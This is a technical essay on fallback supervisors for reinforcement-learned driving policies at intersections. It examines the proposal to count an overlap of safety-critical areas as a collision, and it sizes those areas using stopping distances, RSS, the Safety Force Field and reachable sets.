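# Safety-critical area overlap as a collision criterion, and fallback supervisors for learned driving policies

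## Treating an overlap of safety areas as the collision

A learned driving policy is a decision rule produced by training rather than written by an engineer. It is usually a neural network, and it takes in observations of the traffic, such as the distance and speed of other cars, and outputs an action for the vehicle it drives, called the ego vehicle. Intersections are a hard test for such a policy. They account for around 40% of all accidents in manual driving, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020), and drivers there negotiate with each other in ways that the traffic rules do not capture.

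Tram, Jansson and colleagues (2018), from the Swedish company Zenuity and Chalmers University of Technology, trained a policy that got through simulated intersections in about 98% of attempts. Near the end of their paper, *Learning Negotiating Behavior Between Cars in Intersections using Deep Q-Learning*, they briefly suggested a way to handle the remaining 2%. Each vehicle has a safety-critical area around it that no other road user's area should enter. An overlap of two such areas counts as the collision, and at that moment a separate safety system takes control, so a failure of the policy leads to an intervention and not necessarily to a crash.

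Such a safety system is called a supervisor. It monitors the vehicle, or the policy's plan, and can override the policy. Automatic emergency braking is similar. Control engineers call the general pattern, in which a simple, trusted controller backs up a complicated one, the Simplex architecture. The fallback manoeuvre is what the supervisor makes the vehicle do after taking over, such as braking hard.

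### Learning from reward

The 2018 policy was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in an environment, here a traffic simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each step. The program adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. An episode is one run from start to finish, here one attempt to get across.

A reward often arrives long after the action that earned it. Deep Q-learning, the method that the group used, deals with this by estimating a Q-value for every action in every situation: the total future reward that the vehicle can expect if it takes the action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ. The Q-values of the best possible policy satisfy the equation

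Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ],

where s is the present situation, a the action, r the immediate reward, s′ the situation that follows, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. E stands for the average over everything that chance may bring. A neural network estimates the Q-values, training pushes the two sides of the equation towards each other, and the finished policy takes whichever action has the highest estimate.

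The policy therefore always returns the action with the highest estimated value, even if all its options are poor or the estimates are wrong. It also treats a collision as a large negative reward rather than handling safety separately, so a good enough prospect of other rewards can outweigh a small chance of a collision.

### The 2018 intersection study

In each episode, the ego vehicle drove on a main road toward one or two intersections where traffic crossed, with one to four other cars in view. All cars followed fixed paths, so speed was the only decision. Starting position and speed, the number of other cars, and their intentions varied at random.

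The main difficulty was inferring the other cars' intentions. A "take way" car never slowed for crossing traffic, a "give way" car always yielded, and a cautious car slowed down but did not stop. The policy received only positions, speeds and accelerations, and different intentions can produce the same motion for a while. Tram's doctoral thesis, *Learning When To Drive in Uncertain Scenarios* (2024), works through a case in which a yielding car and a cautious car approach at 12 m/s and begin to brake at the same moment. The cautious car stops braking two seconds later. An observer cannot be certain that the yielding car will stop until about three seconds after it began to brake.

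The policy chose among six short-term goals: keep the set speed, stop before the intersection, or keep a distance to car 1, 2, 3 or 4. A conventional controller turned the chosen goal into an acceleration. Tram and colleagues capped acceleration at 5 m/s² for every car, for comfort and normal driving. A supervisor can use a higher limit. In the 2020 study, for example, Hoel and colleagues allowed 10 m/s² for the fallback action their vehicle took when the policy's confidence was too low.

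An episode ended when the ego vehicle reached the other side, collided or ran out of time. The rewards were these:

- **Success:** 1 − τ/τₘ, where τ is the time used and τₘ the time limit. A quick crossing earns close to 1 and a last-second crossing close to 0.
- **Collision:** −2.
- **Timeout:** −0.1.
- **Every other step:** a small penalty that grows with the square of the jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.
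- **Invalid choice:** a further −1 for following a car that was absent or had already passed.

These values determine how much risk is worth taking. Suppose that the ego vehicle can either go now and finish at half the time limit, with probability p of a collision, or wait and cross without risk at 70% of the limit. If we ignore discounting and jerk, the expected reward is 0.5(1 − p) − 2p, or 0.5 − 2.5p, for going now and 0.3 for waiting. Going now is better whenever p is below 8%. If the alternative is a certain timeout, going is better up to a risk of 24%. So even a policy that maximised this reward perfectly might collide now and then, and some of the failures in the results may come from risks that were worth taking under this reward. Tram and colleagues wanted a car that was not too passive, and a reward that made every risk unacceptable would probably have produced one that never entered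 the intersection.

One version of the network used only the current observation. The other was recurrent, with a memory layer, and was trained on sequences of four observations, which gave it some basis for distinguishing a car that kept braking from one that only eased off. The recurrent version had a success rate of 98% and collided in 0.85% of episodes, compared with 87.5% and 1.75% for the non-recurrent version.

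The success rate counts both collisions and timeouts as failures. To separate them, the group reported a "collision-to-timeout ratio", which was 40% for the best policy. Despite its name, the figure makes sense as the share of failures that were collisions: 2% failures × 40% = 0.8% of episodes, close to the reported 0.85%, which is based on averages. A true ratio of 0.4 collisions per timeout would give only 0.57%. The abstract describes the 98% success rate as the share of crossings without a collision, which slightly understates how often the policy avoided collisions. By the definitions in the results, it avoided them in about 99% of episodes, including about 1% in which it waited until time ran out.

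Tram later reported worse figures for the same design at single and double intersections. The timeouts in the table are the remainder after subtracting successes and collisions.

| Policy and test | Success | Collision | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, 2018 paper | 98% | 0.85% | 1.15% |
| Not recurrent, 2018 paper | 87.5% | 1.75% | 10.75% |
| Recurrent, 2024 thesis, one crossing | 96.1% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
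| Recurrent, 2024 thesis, two crossings | 90.9% | 8.3% | 0.8% |

Memory halved the collisions and removed about nine tenths of the timeouts, so most of the gain came from getting the car to go at all. The thesis figures also show that the 0.85% collision rate is weak evidence by itself. With two crossings close together, one episode in twelve ended in a collision. Tram and colleagues evaluated the policy in batches of 300 episodes, so 0.85% amounts to two or three collisions per batch.

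The success rate also depended on two techniques the group used in training. Experience replay trains the network on samples of stored past steps, and dropout switches off some of its neurons at random during training. The best success rate was 53% without experience replay and 58% without dropout. In both cases nine in ten failures were collisions, so the collision rate was near 40%.

### Overlap and crash

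A simulator detects a collision by checking whether two shapes intersect. Researchers choose the shapes, so a collision rate means little unless the reader knows which ones were used. In *Waymax* (2023), a simulator for driving research, two objects collide when their bounding boxes, viewed from above, overlap in the same time step. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) applies much the same test to boxes with rounded corners. Xie and Liu (2026), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving*, treat cars as points and register a collision when two centres come within 0.5 m of each other, a distance at which real cars would already overlap substantially.

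An overlap occurs when the safety-critical areas of two road users intersect, whereas a crash is physical contact between them. The two events coincide if each area is exactly the body of the vehicle. If the areas are larger, an overlap precedes any crash and may occur without one.

Tram and colleagues (2018) define a collision as an overlap of two areas. They remark that on a real car the area could be the safety-critical area instead of the body. A higher safety system would intervene when two such areas overlapped, so safety, they write, "can still be guaranteed" in the rare cases where the policy finds no good action. *Learning When to Drive in Intersections by Combining Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Tram, Batkovic and colleagues, 2019) repeats the idea. In his thesis, Tram applies it to collision rates of 1 to 3%, which he grants may seem high for an automated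 vehicle. He argues that these collisions can be read as interventions by a collision avoidance system if one enlarges the simulated cars or redefines the collision state.

The 2018 study did not simulate such a system. Each episode stopped when the two areas overlapped, so the results include no takeovers, no emergency braking, and no count of crashes that braking would have prevented. The paper does not state how large the areas were. Tram places guaranteeing safety outside the scope of his thesis and calls it very difficult for a method that learns from data.

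The 0.85% reported as crashes cannot simply be relabeled as interventions, either. If the simulated areas were the size of the cars, 0.85% was a crash rate, and a supervisor that waits for the overlap acts too late. If they were larger, 0.85% was an intervention rate, but only for areas of that size. Enlarging the areas around an already trained policy will produce more overlaps, including many in which the cars would have passed each other without touching. A takeover in such a case is a false intervention, and a car that brakes hard for no reason surprises its passengers and the driver behind.

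### How much is left for the supervisor

A rate of 0.85% is one collision in about 118 crossings. For human drivers, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km across the United States, and as many as one per 24,800 km in San Francisco. A car that crashed once in 118 crossings would match the San Francisco figure only if it met such a crossing every 210 km. The comparison is rough, because the simulator fills every episode with conflicting traffic and most real crossings are quieter, but city drivers meet intersections every few hundred metres.

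Newer policies collide less often, but they still collide. In October 2026 Xie and Liu compared four learning methods at a simulated intersection without traffic lights, with 20,000 test runs for each. Deep Q-learning collided in 79 runs, or 0.40%, and the rate rose to 1.06% when all four other cars crossed the ego vehicle's path. The best method collided once, but its training requires a model that predicts exactly how the traffic will move. The problem was also easier than the one from 2018, because the other cars drove at constant speed and the policy did not have to infer their intentions. Because all four methods had collisions, Xie and Liu recommend adding a safety mechanism when such a policy is deployed, such as a check for collisions over the next few moments.

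They also computed a reference solution using a slow search with full information about the situation, which took about six minutes per decision. It found a way across without a collision from every starting state. So a safe course existed at the start of every run that ended badly, and the policy missed it. The policy may therefore have caused some of the cases in the 2018 remark where "a good action could not be found". The supervisor takes over only after the policy has made the situation worse, perhaps over several seconds, and by then the safe course may be gone.

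Not every failure produces an overlap. The policies in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), trained for the streets of Tartu, Estonia, negotiated purpose-built intersection scenarios without collisions, but they disregarded stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. A supervisor that reacts only to overlaps would not flag such driving until another driver failed to cooperate.

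### The claim as five premises

The 2018 remark leaves some steps of its argument unstated. Getting from "the supervisor intervenes at the overlap" to "safety is guaranteed" requires five premises, each of which can be checked separately. The following sections discuss the premises in order, then the remaining risk and the evidence for approval. They use "demand" to mean a situation in which the policy alone would crash.

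1. **The area is large enough.** When two areas first overlap, enough distance and time must remain to prevent contact. This depends on speeds, on braking power and on delays, and one can calculate it. An area no larger than the car's body fails at any speed.

2. **The supervisor sees the overlap.** A simulator holds the exact position of every car. On the road the supervisor has to estimate positions from sensors, and for a car hidden behind a parked van it may have no estimate at all.

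3. **The takeover comes in time.** Some delay always separates the overlap from the moment when the brakes bite. The 2018 study did not have to deal with this delay, since its episodes ended at the overlap. A supervisor may also have to act on a predicted overlap and not wait for an actual one.

4. **The fallback manoeuvre works from where the policy left the car.** Hard braking helps a car that is still short of the crossing lane. If its front is already in that lane, the same braking may park it in the path of the car that it was meant to avoid. In the 2018 traffic a "take way" car would not slow down to help.

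5. **The supervisor does not fail together with the policy.** If both rely on the same camera, and the camera misses a pedestrian, then the policy drives on and the supervisor finds no overlap to react to. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It does the most damage of the five, because it makes the supervisor fail in exactly the situations that call for it.

A guarantee requires all five conditions to hold in every demand. If they hold in most demands, the supervisor still prevents most of the crashes, and the share it prevents is its coverage. A claim about coverage is weaker than the 2018 claim, but engineers can measure coverage.

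## How large the safety-critical area must be

A safety-critical area is large enough if the fallback manoeuvre can still avoid a crash from every state in which two areas first touch, as long as other road users stay within stated limits. A state is the positions, headings and speeds of both vehicles at one moment. No car can protect itself against a driver who is determined to hit it, so every rule for drawing the area assumes limits on how hard other road users brake, accelerate or steer.

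### States from which a crash is certain

A vehicle is in an inevitable collision state when it will crash whatever it does from then on. *Inevitable Collision States* introduced the concept, which takes into account both the limits of the vehicle and the movement of the obstacles. In *The region of inevitable collision*, LaValle (2020) gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h toward a large wall 2 m away, which can no longer avoid the wall by braking or steering. In his simplest model, a point moves along a line and can change its speed by at most one unit per unit of time. It needs a distance of v²/2 to stop from speed v, so the inevitable collision states extend in front of an obstacle by a distance that grows with the square of the speed and is zero at a standstill.

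A safety-critical area the size of the car's body is too small, because it first overlaps an obstacle at the moment of the crash. At 10 m/s on a good dry road, a car heading for a wide obstacle can no longer avoid it from about 6 m away, even if the car reacts instantly.

The safety-critical area must contain every state in which the supervisor's own manoeuvre would fail to prevent a collision. These include more than the inevitable collision states, because the supervisor cannot perform every manoeuvre. At 10 m/s and 8 m from a parked car, for example, a quick driver might still swerve around it, but a supervisor that can only brake, and only after a half-second delay, will hit it.

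Nobody computes this set of states exactly for real traffic. LaValle writes that planning programs leave it out because it is too complicated, and that there is no practical way to tell whether a state belongs to it. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most approximations are either overly conservative or lack a proper guarantee. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff attribute the difficulty to the number of dimensions, because the amount of computation grows very quickly with it. Designers instead choose a simple shape meant to contain all the dangerous states, and accept that it also contains harmless ones.

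The condition also requires the supervisor to act at first touch, which it cannot do if a road user appears already inside the area, for example from behind a van. Braking can then be too late. In *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that inserts hazards into a car's path, braking at up to 8 m/s² could not prevent an at-fault crash in 22% of the samples from one dataset and 28% from the other when the look-ahead was half a second. At longer look-aheads there were no such samples. A car travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle half a second ahead has a distance of 0.5v in which to stop. Braking at 8 m/s² takes v²/16, so the car cannot stop in time if it is travelling faster than 8 m/s.

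### Padding and stopping distance

The simplest area is the car's outline plus a fixed margin on every side. The margin must be small enough that cars passing each other normally don't trigger the supervisor. In lanes 3.5 m wide, two cars 1.8 m wide drive 1.7 m apart, so each car's margin can be at most 0.85 m. The same margin at the front gives a warning distance of 1.7 m. With a delay of half a second and braking at 8 m/s², a car can stop within that distance only from speeds up to 2.6 m/s, about 9 km/h. A fixed margin can therefore work at low speeds, such as in a car park.

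A better area grows with speed. Suppose that a time ρ passes between the overlap and the moment when the brakes bite. The car covers vρ in that time. It then slows down at a constant rate b and stands still after v/b seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers another v²/2b. The stopping distance is the sum:

d = vρ + v²/2b.

The size of the safety-critical area depends on the value chosen for b. *SPOT*, Koschi and Althoff's tool for predicting where other vehicles could go, uses 8 m/s² for a good dry road, which corresponds to a friction coefficient of 0.82. The table gives the distances for a car travelling at 10 m/s with a delay of half a second, during which it covers 5 m.

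| Braking | Where the value comes from | Braking distance | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s² | Limit for the fallback action in the 2020 study | 5 m | 10 m |
| 8 m/s² | Good dry road | 6.25 m | 11.25 m |
| 5 m/s² | Cap for all cars in the 2018 study | 10 m | 15 m |
| 4 m/s² | Wet road | 12.5 m | 17.5 m |

Between 10 m and 15 m, the supervisor can stop the car when the policy cannot, provided the road has enough grip. For example, a policy that never brakes harder than 5 m/s² cannot stop within 12 m, but a supervisor that can use the car's full braking power can.

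If the safety-critical area is shorter than the car's stopping distance, the resulting collision can be serious. For a car travelling at 10 m/s, an area sized for a dry road is 11.25 m long. The car covers 5 m of that before it brakes. If the road is wet, braking at 4 m/s² over the remaining 6.25 m slows the car only to 7.1 m/s, so it hits the obstacle with half its original kinetic energy. Higher speed also lengthens the stopping distance. At 20 m/s on the dry road it is 35 m, about three times the distance at 10 m/s.

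Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, list further influences on b. On a descent, gravity pulls against the brakes. By the formula above, a 10% descent lengthens the stopping distance from 11.25 m to about 12.2 m on the dry road, and from 17.5 m to 21.6 m on the wet one. In a bend, the tyres must also supply the sideways force, which leaves less grip for braking. A car that takes a bend of 21 m radius at 10 m/s needs 4.8 m/s² for the turn, and if its tyres can supply 8 m/s² in total, about 6.4 m/s² is left for braking. Overheated or wet brakes and worn tyres also reduce b, and the car may not detect these conditions.

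Brakes also need time to build up pressure. If the braking force rises evenly over 0.4 s, a car travelling at 10 m/s needs almost 2 m more to stop than the formula gives. A designer can account for this by adding half of the build-up time to the delay.

### Distances that allow for the other car's movement

Stopping distance treats everything ahead as a wall. In moving traffic this wastes space, because the car in front also needs some distance to stop. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, a model from the company Mobileye, takes this into account. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, define the safe distance behind another car as

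d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B,

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and a is the strongest acceleration that the rear car may still apply during its response time ρ. The rear car then brakes by at least b, and the front car brakes by at most B. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers in the worst case, and the last is what the front car covers before it stops.

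The safe distance is 11.1 m when both cars travel at 10 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². It rises to 17.35 m if B is infinite, meaning that the front car can stop instantly.

For cars side by side, let car 1 be on the left and count sideways speed to the right as positive. Both may accelerate sideways toward each other by a for the response time, after which car 1 has the speed v₁′ = v₁ + aρ and car 2 has v₂′ = v₂ − aρ. Both then cancel their sideways speed at the rate b. The safe distance is

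d = m + [ (v₁ + v₁′)ρ/2 + v₁′²/2b − (v₂ + v₂′)ρ/2 + v₂′²/2b ],

where the bracket counts as zero if it is negative, and m is a small distance that must remain at the end. With a = b = 1 m/s², ρ = 0.5 s and m = 0.2 m, two cars that drive straight need 0.7 m between them, which normal lanes provide. If one of them drifts toward the other at 1 m/s, they need 2.2 m, which normal lanes do not.

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only if the distance is too short both lengthwise and sideways. The safety-critical area is therefore long in front, narrow at the sides, and different for each neighbour, rather than evenly padded. For two cars approaching head-on, the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances.

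The proof that this works follows the same steps as the argument behind the 2018 remark. Before a crash, the distance must at some moment change from safe to unsafe. At that moment it is, by definition, still just long enough for the prescribed response. If the rear car responds as prescribed, it either stops in time or the distance becomes safe again, and the same argument applies the next time it becomes unsafe. The change from safe to unsafe corresponds to the first overlap, and the prescribed response to the fallback manoeuvre. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked proof of the lengthwise part in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. *Vision Zero* (2019) derives the distances for a different braking profile, intended for systems that assist human drivers, and the guarantees still hold.

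The proofs establish that no crash happens if everybody keeps to the assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rule out a stronger guarantee, because a car in the middle lane of a full motorway has no action that protects it from all its neighbours. A very large B covers more of what real drivers do, but the car then has to treat each vehicle ahead as if it were stationary, which makes normal traffic impossible. They want regulators to set reasonable values for the parameters.

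In work supported by Intel, which owned Mobileye, Koopman and colleagues found a case that the formula gets wrong. The formula compares the points where the two cars come to rest. If the rear car has better brakes, it can hit the front car before either stops, even though its calculated resting point is further back. Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, the front car brakes at 4 m/s², and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² after one second. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the rear car closes in by 2 m during its response time and by another 2 m before the speeds are equal, so it must start at least 4 m behind. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the rear car brakes more weakly than the front car. Koopman and colleagues added a term that covers it.

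They worry more about the range of the results. For two cars at 25 m/s, they calculated distances from 1.4 m, for a car with excellent brakes behind one with poor grip, to 727 m, for a car on ice behind one that can stop almost at once. Two cars that both brake well need about 40 m. No single distance suits all these conditions, and a car that always kept the largest one would be useless. They propose dividing the operating conditions into many small regions, such as a flat dry motorway or an icy hill, and proving a distance for each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right region. This is a sensible way to organise the problem, but the supervisor then depends on an estimate of the road surface that may be wrong just after the surface changes.

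### Claimed sets

The Safety Force Field, developed by the chip company NVIDIA, comes closest to the proposal of Tram and colleagues, because it is also triggered by an overlap. In *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field*, Nistér, Lee and colleagues (2019) assign each road user a safety procedure, which for a car means braking firmly to a stop while holding its course. They also set a limit on how hard the car can brake. The car's claimed set is all the space it could occupy between these two ways of braking, at each moment until it stops and afterwards. When two claimed sets are about to intersect, both road users must carry out their safety procedures or do something at least as good.

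Because the sets include time, two cars can use the same piece of road without their sets intersecting if one has left before the other could arrive. For two cars driving toward each other, the sets first touch when the sum of the stopping distances equals the gap. A car's claimed set does not grow while the car carries out its safety procedure, so if all the cars begin their procedures before their sets intersect, the sets will never intersect and the cars are guaranteed not to collide.

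In a slow traffic jam, a car changing lanes has to push diagonally into a gap. For a while it is too close to the car behind it both lengthwise and sideways, so a rule that requires at least one of those distances to be safe forbids the manoeuvre. Claimed sets allow it because they are short at walking pace. For a pedestrian who may not be paying attention, the procedure can be "run in any direction", and the set becomes a disc whose size is limited by how fast people run.

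RSS includes the response time in its formula. Nistér and colleagues leave it to the manufacturer because, they argue, a standard should describe behaviour that others can observe. A car that responds slowly then has to brake earlier relative to what its sensors report. This is reasonable for a standard, but anyone who uses the claimed set as the safety-critical area has to add the distance travelled during the delay. At 10 m/s, a half-second delay adds 5 m to the 6.25 m braking distance.

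### Everywhere the other car could be

Both models make assumptions about what a driver in front or alongside will and won't do. A reachable set, which contains every position another vehicle could reach by a given time, needs fewer assumptions. If a vehicle can accelerate by at most a in any direction, then after t seconds it lies within a circle of radius ½at² around the point it would have reached at constant velocity. With a = 8 m/s², the radius is 1 m after half a second, 4 m after one second and 36 m after three.

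Koschi and Althoff's SPOT shrinks these circles by assuming that vehicles do not leave the road, drive backwards in a lane or exceed the speed limit by more than a set factor, and that engines lose pulling power at high speed. If a driver violates one of these assumptions, the program drops it for that driver, and the set of positions the vehicle could reach grows. The ego vehicle's plan is safe if the space the vehicle occupies never intersects any of these sets and the plan ends in a manoeuvre to a safe state. Predicting three seconds ahead took less than 0.05 s in all the scenarios they tested.

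The longer the fallback manoeuvre takes, the more road space the safety-critical area covers. Stopping from 10 m/s takes 1.75 s, including a half-second delay before braking, and gives a circle with a radius of 12.25 m. Stopping from 20 m/s takes 3 s. The next table compares the gap that each way of drawing the area requires at 10 m/s. All cars brake at 8 m/s² after the same half-second delay, and the RSS gap is calculated with no acceleration during that delay. The circles are drawn without SPOT's traffic rules.

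| Area | Parked car ahead | Car ahead at the same speed | Car approaching head-on at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 m of padding on each car | 1.7 m | 1.7 m | 1.7 m |
| Stopping distance in front of each car | 11.25 m | 11.25 m | 22.5 m |
| RSS | 11.25 m | 5 m | 22.5 m |
| Claimed sets, without the delay | 6.25 m | 0 m | 12.5 m |
| Circle of reachable positions | 11.25 m | 6 m | 41 m |

The distance is as long as 41 m because it allows for an oncoming driver who accelerates at full power toward the ego vehicle. Even so, it ensures only that the ego vehicle has stopped by the time the other car reaches it.

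Fitting the predicted sets to a driver's behaviour so far can reduce the area they cover. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) takes this approach and reports that 89.13% of 1,500 predicted sets contained the other vehicle's planned position. The share was 100% for the first two time steps and fell to 76.67% at the tenth. Errors occurred mainly when a vehicle began a new manoeuvre. The paper does not consider this critical, because the program updates its predictions at every step. For a supervisor it is a serious problem, because a sudden change of behaviour is a likely cause of a demand on it, and an update is useless if it arrives after the last chance to brake.

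The main dispute over these methods is how much to assume about other drivers. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) argues that a guarantee against the worst case would rule out merging and unprotected left turns in common traffic, unless vehicles communicate. It recommends giving up the guarantee and managing the risk of a crash. In *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, Koschi and Althoff (2020) in effect reject the worst case as the standard. They assume that others do only what traffic law allows, with some tolerance, and promise that the ego vehicle will not cause a crash. They consider this limited guarantee better than none. They tested their method in a BMW test car in real traffic and report that it did not make the car overly cautious.

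The two positions are compatible because they concern different guarantees. But the 2018 remark is about vehicle safety and does not mention fault. Its simulated traffic includes drivers who never yield, so a guarantee limited to lawful behaviour does not cover all of it.

Reachable sets can also cover vehicles hidden from the sensors. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) assumes that a car may be hidden wherever the sensors cannot see, with any plausible position and speed, and predicts a reachable set for it. In three intersection scenarios, the planner prevented all crashes and still got through traffic quickly enough. This helps at corners and near parked vans, where the system can identify the areas its sensors cannot see, but not when the sensors fail to detect a pedestrian in plain view. A later section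 covers that problem.

### Crossings, where braking can come too late and too early

In a queue of cars, the only risk to a car that brakes early is being hit from behind. At a crossing, braking early can also leave the car in the path of other cars.

Let the ego vehicle drive at speed v, with its front a distance s from a crossing lane of width w, and let L be the length of the vehicle. Another car will reach the shared patch of road in T seconds. The ego vehicle can stop short of it if

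s ≥ vρ + v²/2b,

and at constant speed it can clear the patch in time if

s + w + L ≤ vT.

If neither condition holds, the car can neither stop before the lane nor clear it in time. A 4 m car travelling at 10 m/s towards a lane 3.5 m wide, with a half-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², can stop if its distance to the lane, s, is at least 11.25 m. If the other car is 1.5 s away, the first car can clear the lane if s is at most 7.5 m. Between 7.5 m and 11.25 m, it can do neither. On the wet road, this range extends from 7.5 m to 17.5 m.

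The trap disappears if the other car is far enough away. Setting the two limits equal gives the smallest sufficient time:

T = ρ + v/2b + (w + L)/v.

For the 4 m car at 10 m/s this is 1.875 s. Driving more slowly does not necessarily shorten it. The time rises to 2.3 s at 5 m/s, because the car takes longer to get out of the way, and to 2.1 s at 20 m/s. A 12 m bus at 10 m/s needs almost 2.7 s. Accelerating shortens the trap but does not remove it. If the 4 m car can speed up at 3 m/s² after the delay, it can clear from 9 m instead of 7.5 m, but this does not help a supervisor that can only brake.

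An area that reaches the full stopping distance ahead can still be too small. Suppose both cars drive at 10 m/s, and each has an area as wide as its lane that reaches 11.25 m ahead, the full stopping distance. When the ego vehicle is 11.25 m from the shared patch, the other car is 15 m from it, so the areas do not overlap yet. They first overlap 0.375 s later, when the other car is 11.25 m from the patch and the ego vehicle is only 7.5 m from it. If the ego vehicle brakes then, it stops across the other car's lane. If it drives on, it needs 1.5 s to clear the patch, but the other car arrives in 1.125 s.

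If the other driver also brakes when the areas overlap, as the rules of the Safety Force Field require, that car stops just short of the patch and the two cars do not collide. The "take way" cars of the 2018 study would not brake. For these cars, the area on the crossing road must cover the 18.75 m that the other car travels in 1.875 s, or 27.5 m if that car may also accelerate at 5 m/s², the cap in that study. So an area of one stopping distance around each car satisfies the condition only if both drivers respond.

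RSS has separate rules for crossing routes. A distance is safe if the car without priority can stop before the other route, or if the car behind can brake in time for the car in front. It is also safe if the two cars cannot be at any shared point at the same time. This last rule matters for false interventions too. In the example, a car 3 m from the patch will have passed before the ego vehicle gets there, but a fixed area would still overlap with it.

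Designs differ in whether the collision check considers right of way. RSS uses it to decide who must brake first, although a driver with a green light must still stop for a car stuck in the junction. Nistér and colleagues keep traffic rules out of the collision check so that a misread sign or traffic light cannot switch it off. Their approach is safer for a supervisor, but the supervisor will sometimes intervene when a driver was about to yield.

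### Computing the overlap

The areas are usually rectangles at different angles. A standard way to check whether two of them overlap is the separating-axis test. Two convex shapes are apart exactly when a straight line fits between them, and for rectangles one needs to try only four directions, the length and width directions of each. For a direction n, written as an arrow of length one, project both rectangles onto it. The distance between the centres c₁ and c₂ becomes |n·(c₂ − c₁)|. A rectangle of length l and width w, with its sides along the directions p and q, has the half-width

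r = (l/2)|n·p| + (w/2)|n·q|.

The rectangles are apart if the distance exceeds r₁ + r₂ in any of the four directions, and they overlap otherwise.

Two cars each measure 4 m by 1.8 m. The second car's centre is 2.4 m ahead and 2.4 m to the right of the first's, and the second car points 45° to the left, as if merging. The cars' half-extents add up to 4.05 m along the first car's length and 2.95 m along its width. Both sums exceed the 2.4 m between the centres in those directions, so a program that checked only those directions would report an overlap. Along the second car's width, however, the centres are 3.39 m apart and the half-extents add up to 2.95 m, which leaves a gap of 0.44 m.

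The overlap test is exact for the rectangles it receives, so the rectangles must allow for measurement errors. SPOT enlarges each vehicle by the uncertainty of its dimensions and starts from ranges of position and speed. Nistér and colleagues use the edge of each confidence interval, taking the nearest plausible position and the highest plausible speed toward the ego vehicle. A heading error of 2° moves the corner of a 4 m car by about 7 cm, but it moves the far end of an area that reaches 11.25 m ahead by almost half a metre. If a car is travelling at 11 m/s and the supervisor's estimate is 10 m/s, the stopping distance is 1.8 m longer than calculated. Koopman and colleagues add that no finite margin covers every possible run of bad measurements, so a margin based on a confidence interval is sufficient only with some probability.

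The remaining source of error is the time between checks for overlap. The highway recordings that Krasowski and colleagues used to train a policy with reachable-set checks have a step of 0.04 s, or 25 steps per second. In that time, a car at 20 m/s moves 0.8 m, and two cars approaching each other at that speed close in by 1.6 m. The supervisor can therefore detect an overlap up to 0.8 m or 1.6 m too late, and it can miss a brief contact between two corners if the contact falls between checks. With the longer half-second steps of SPOT, a car at 20 m/s moves 10 m per step, and two cars could pass through each other undetected if the program checked only single moments.

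Koschi and Althoff warn in their 2020 paper that checking for overlap only at discrete times gives no guarantee for the time between checks. Their tool SPOT covers the whole interval by enclosing the circles at the start and end of each step, and everything between them, in one polygon. A simpler supervisor can lengthen its areas by the distance the cars travel in one step.

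## Training and testing a policy when overlap counts as failure

A designer who has chosen a safety-critical area can also use it in the simulator. An overlap then ends the training episode and triggers the penalty otherwise given for a crash. This changes both the trained policy and the meaning of every collision rate measured afterwards.

### How a larger area changes the policy

A good policy seldom crashes, so it has few failures to learn from. At the 0.40% rate that Xie and Liu measured for deep Q-learning, the penalty occurs about once in 250 episodes. A larger safety-critical area penalizes near misses too, and it applies the penalty earlier. If a car's area reaches 11.25 m ahead and the car drives towards a parked van at 10 m/s, the penalty comes 1.1 seconds before the car would hit the van. The policy then makes fewer decisions between a mistake and its penalty, which makes the mistake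 easier to learn from.

Counting overlaps as failures also makes the policy more cautious. In the earlier example with the 2018 reward values, going now was better than waiting for a safe gap if the risk was below 8%. Suppose going now leads to a crash in 2% of cases and to an overlap of the larger areas in 10%. The expected reward for going is 0.45 if only crashes count, compared with 0.3 for waiting. Counting overlaps lowers the reward for going to 0.25, so the policy waits. In dense traffic there may be no better gap to wait for. If every gap carries a 30% chance of an overlap, the expected reward is −0.25 for going and −0.1 for sitting still until time runs out, so the policy with the highest expected reward never crosses.

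Ending the episode at the overlap also means that the policy is never trained on what comes afterwards, so its Q-values for those situations are guesses. This matters only if the supervisor fails to take over at an overlap or hands control back while the areas still overlap.

### Why the overlap rate needs measuring again

A collision rate measured with one area is a lower limit on the rate for any area that contains it, but it doesn't show how much higher that rate might be. For example, two policies might each touch another car in 1% of crossings. In the other 99%, the first always stays at least 5 m away, while the second passes within half a metre a third of the time. With 1 m of padding around every car, the first policy's overlap rate is still 1%, but the second's is at least 34%.

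Training tends to produce policies that keep small margins. If the reward favors speed and ignores any distance outside the safety-critical area, the policy can increase its reward by cutting its margin to almost nothing. The designer therefore has to remeasure the overlap rate whenever the area changes, even if only the assumed braking power or delay is different, and again after retraining the policy with the new area.

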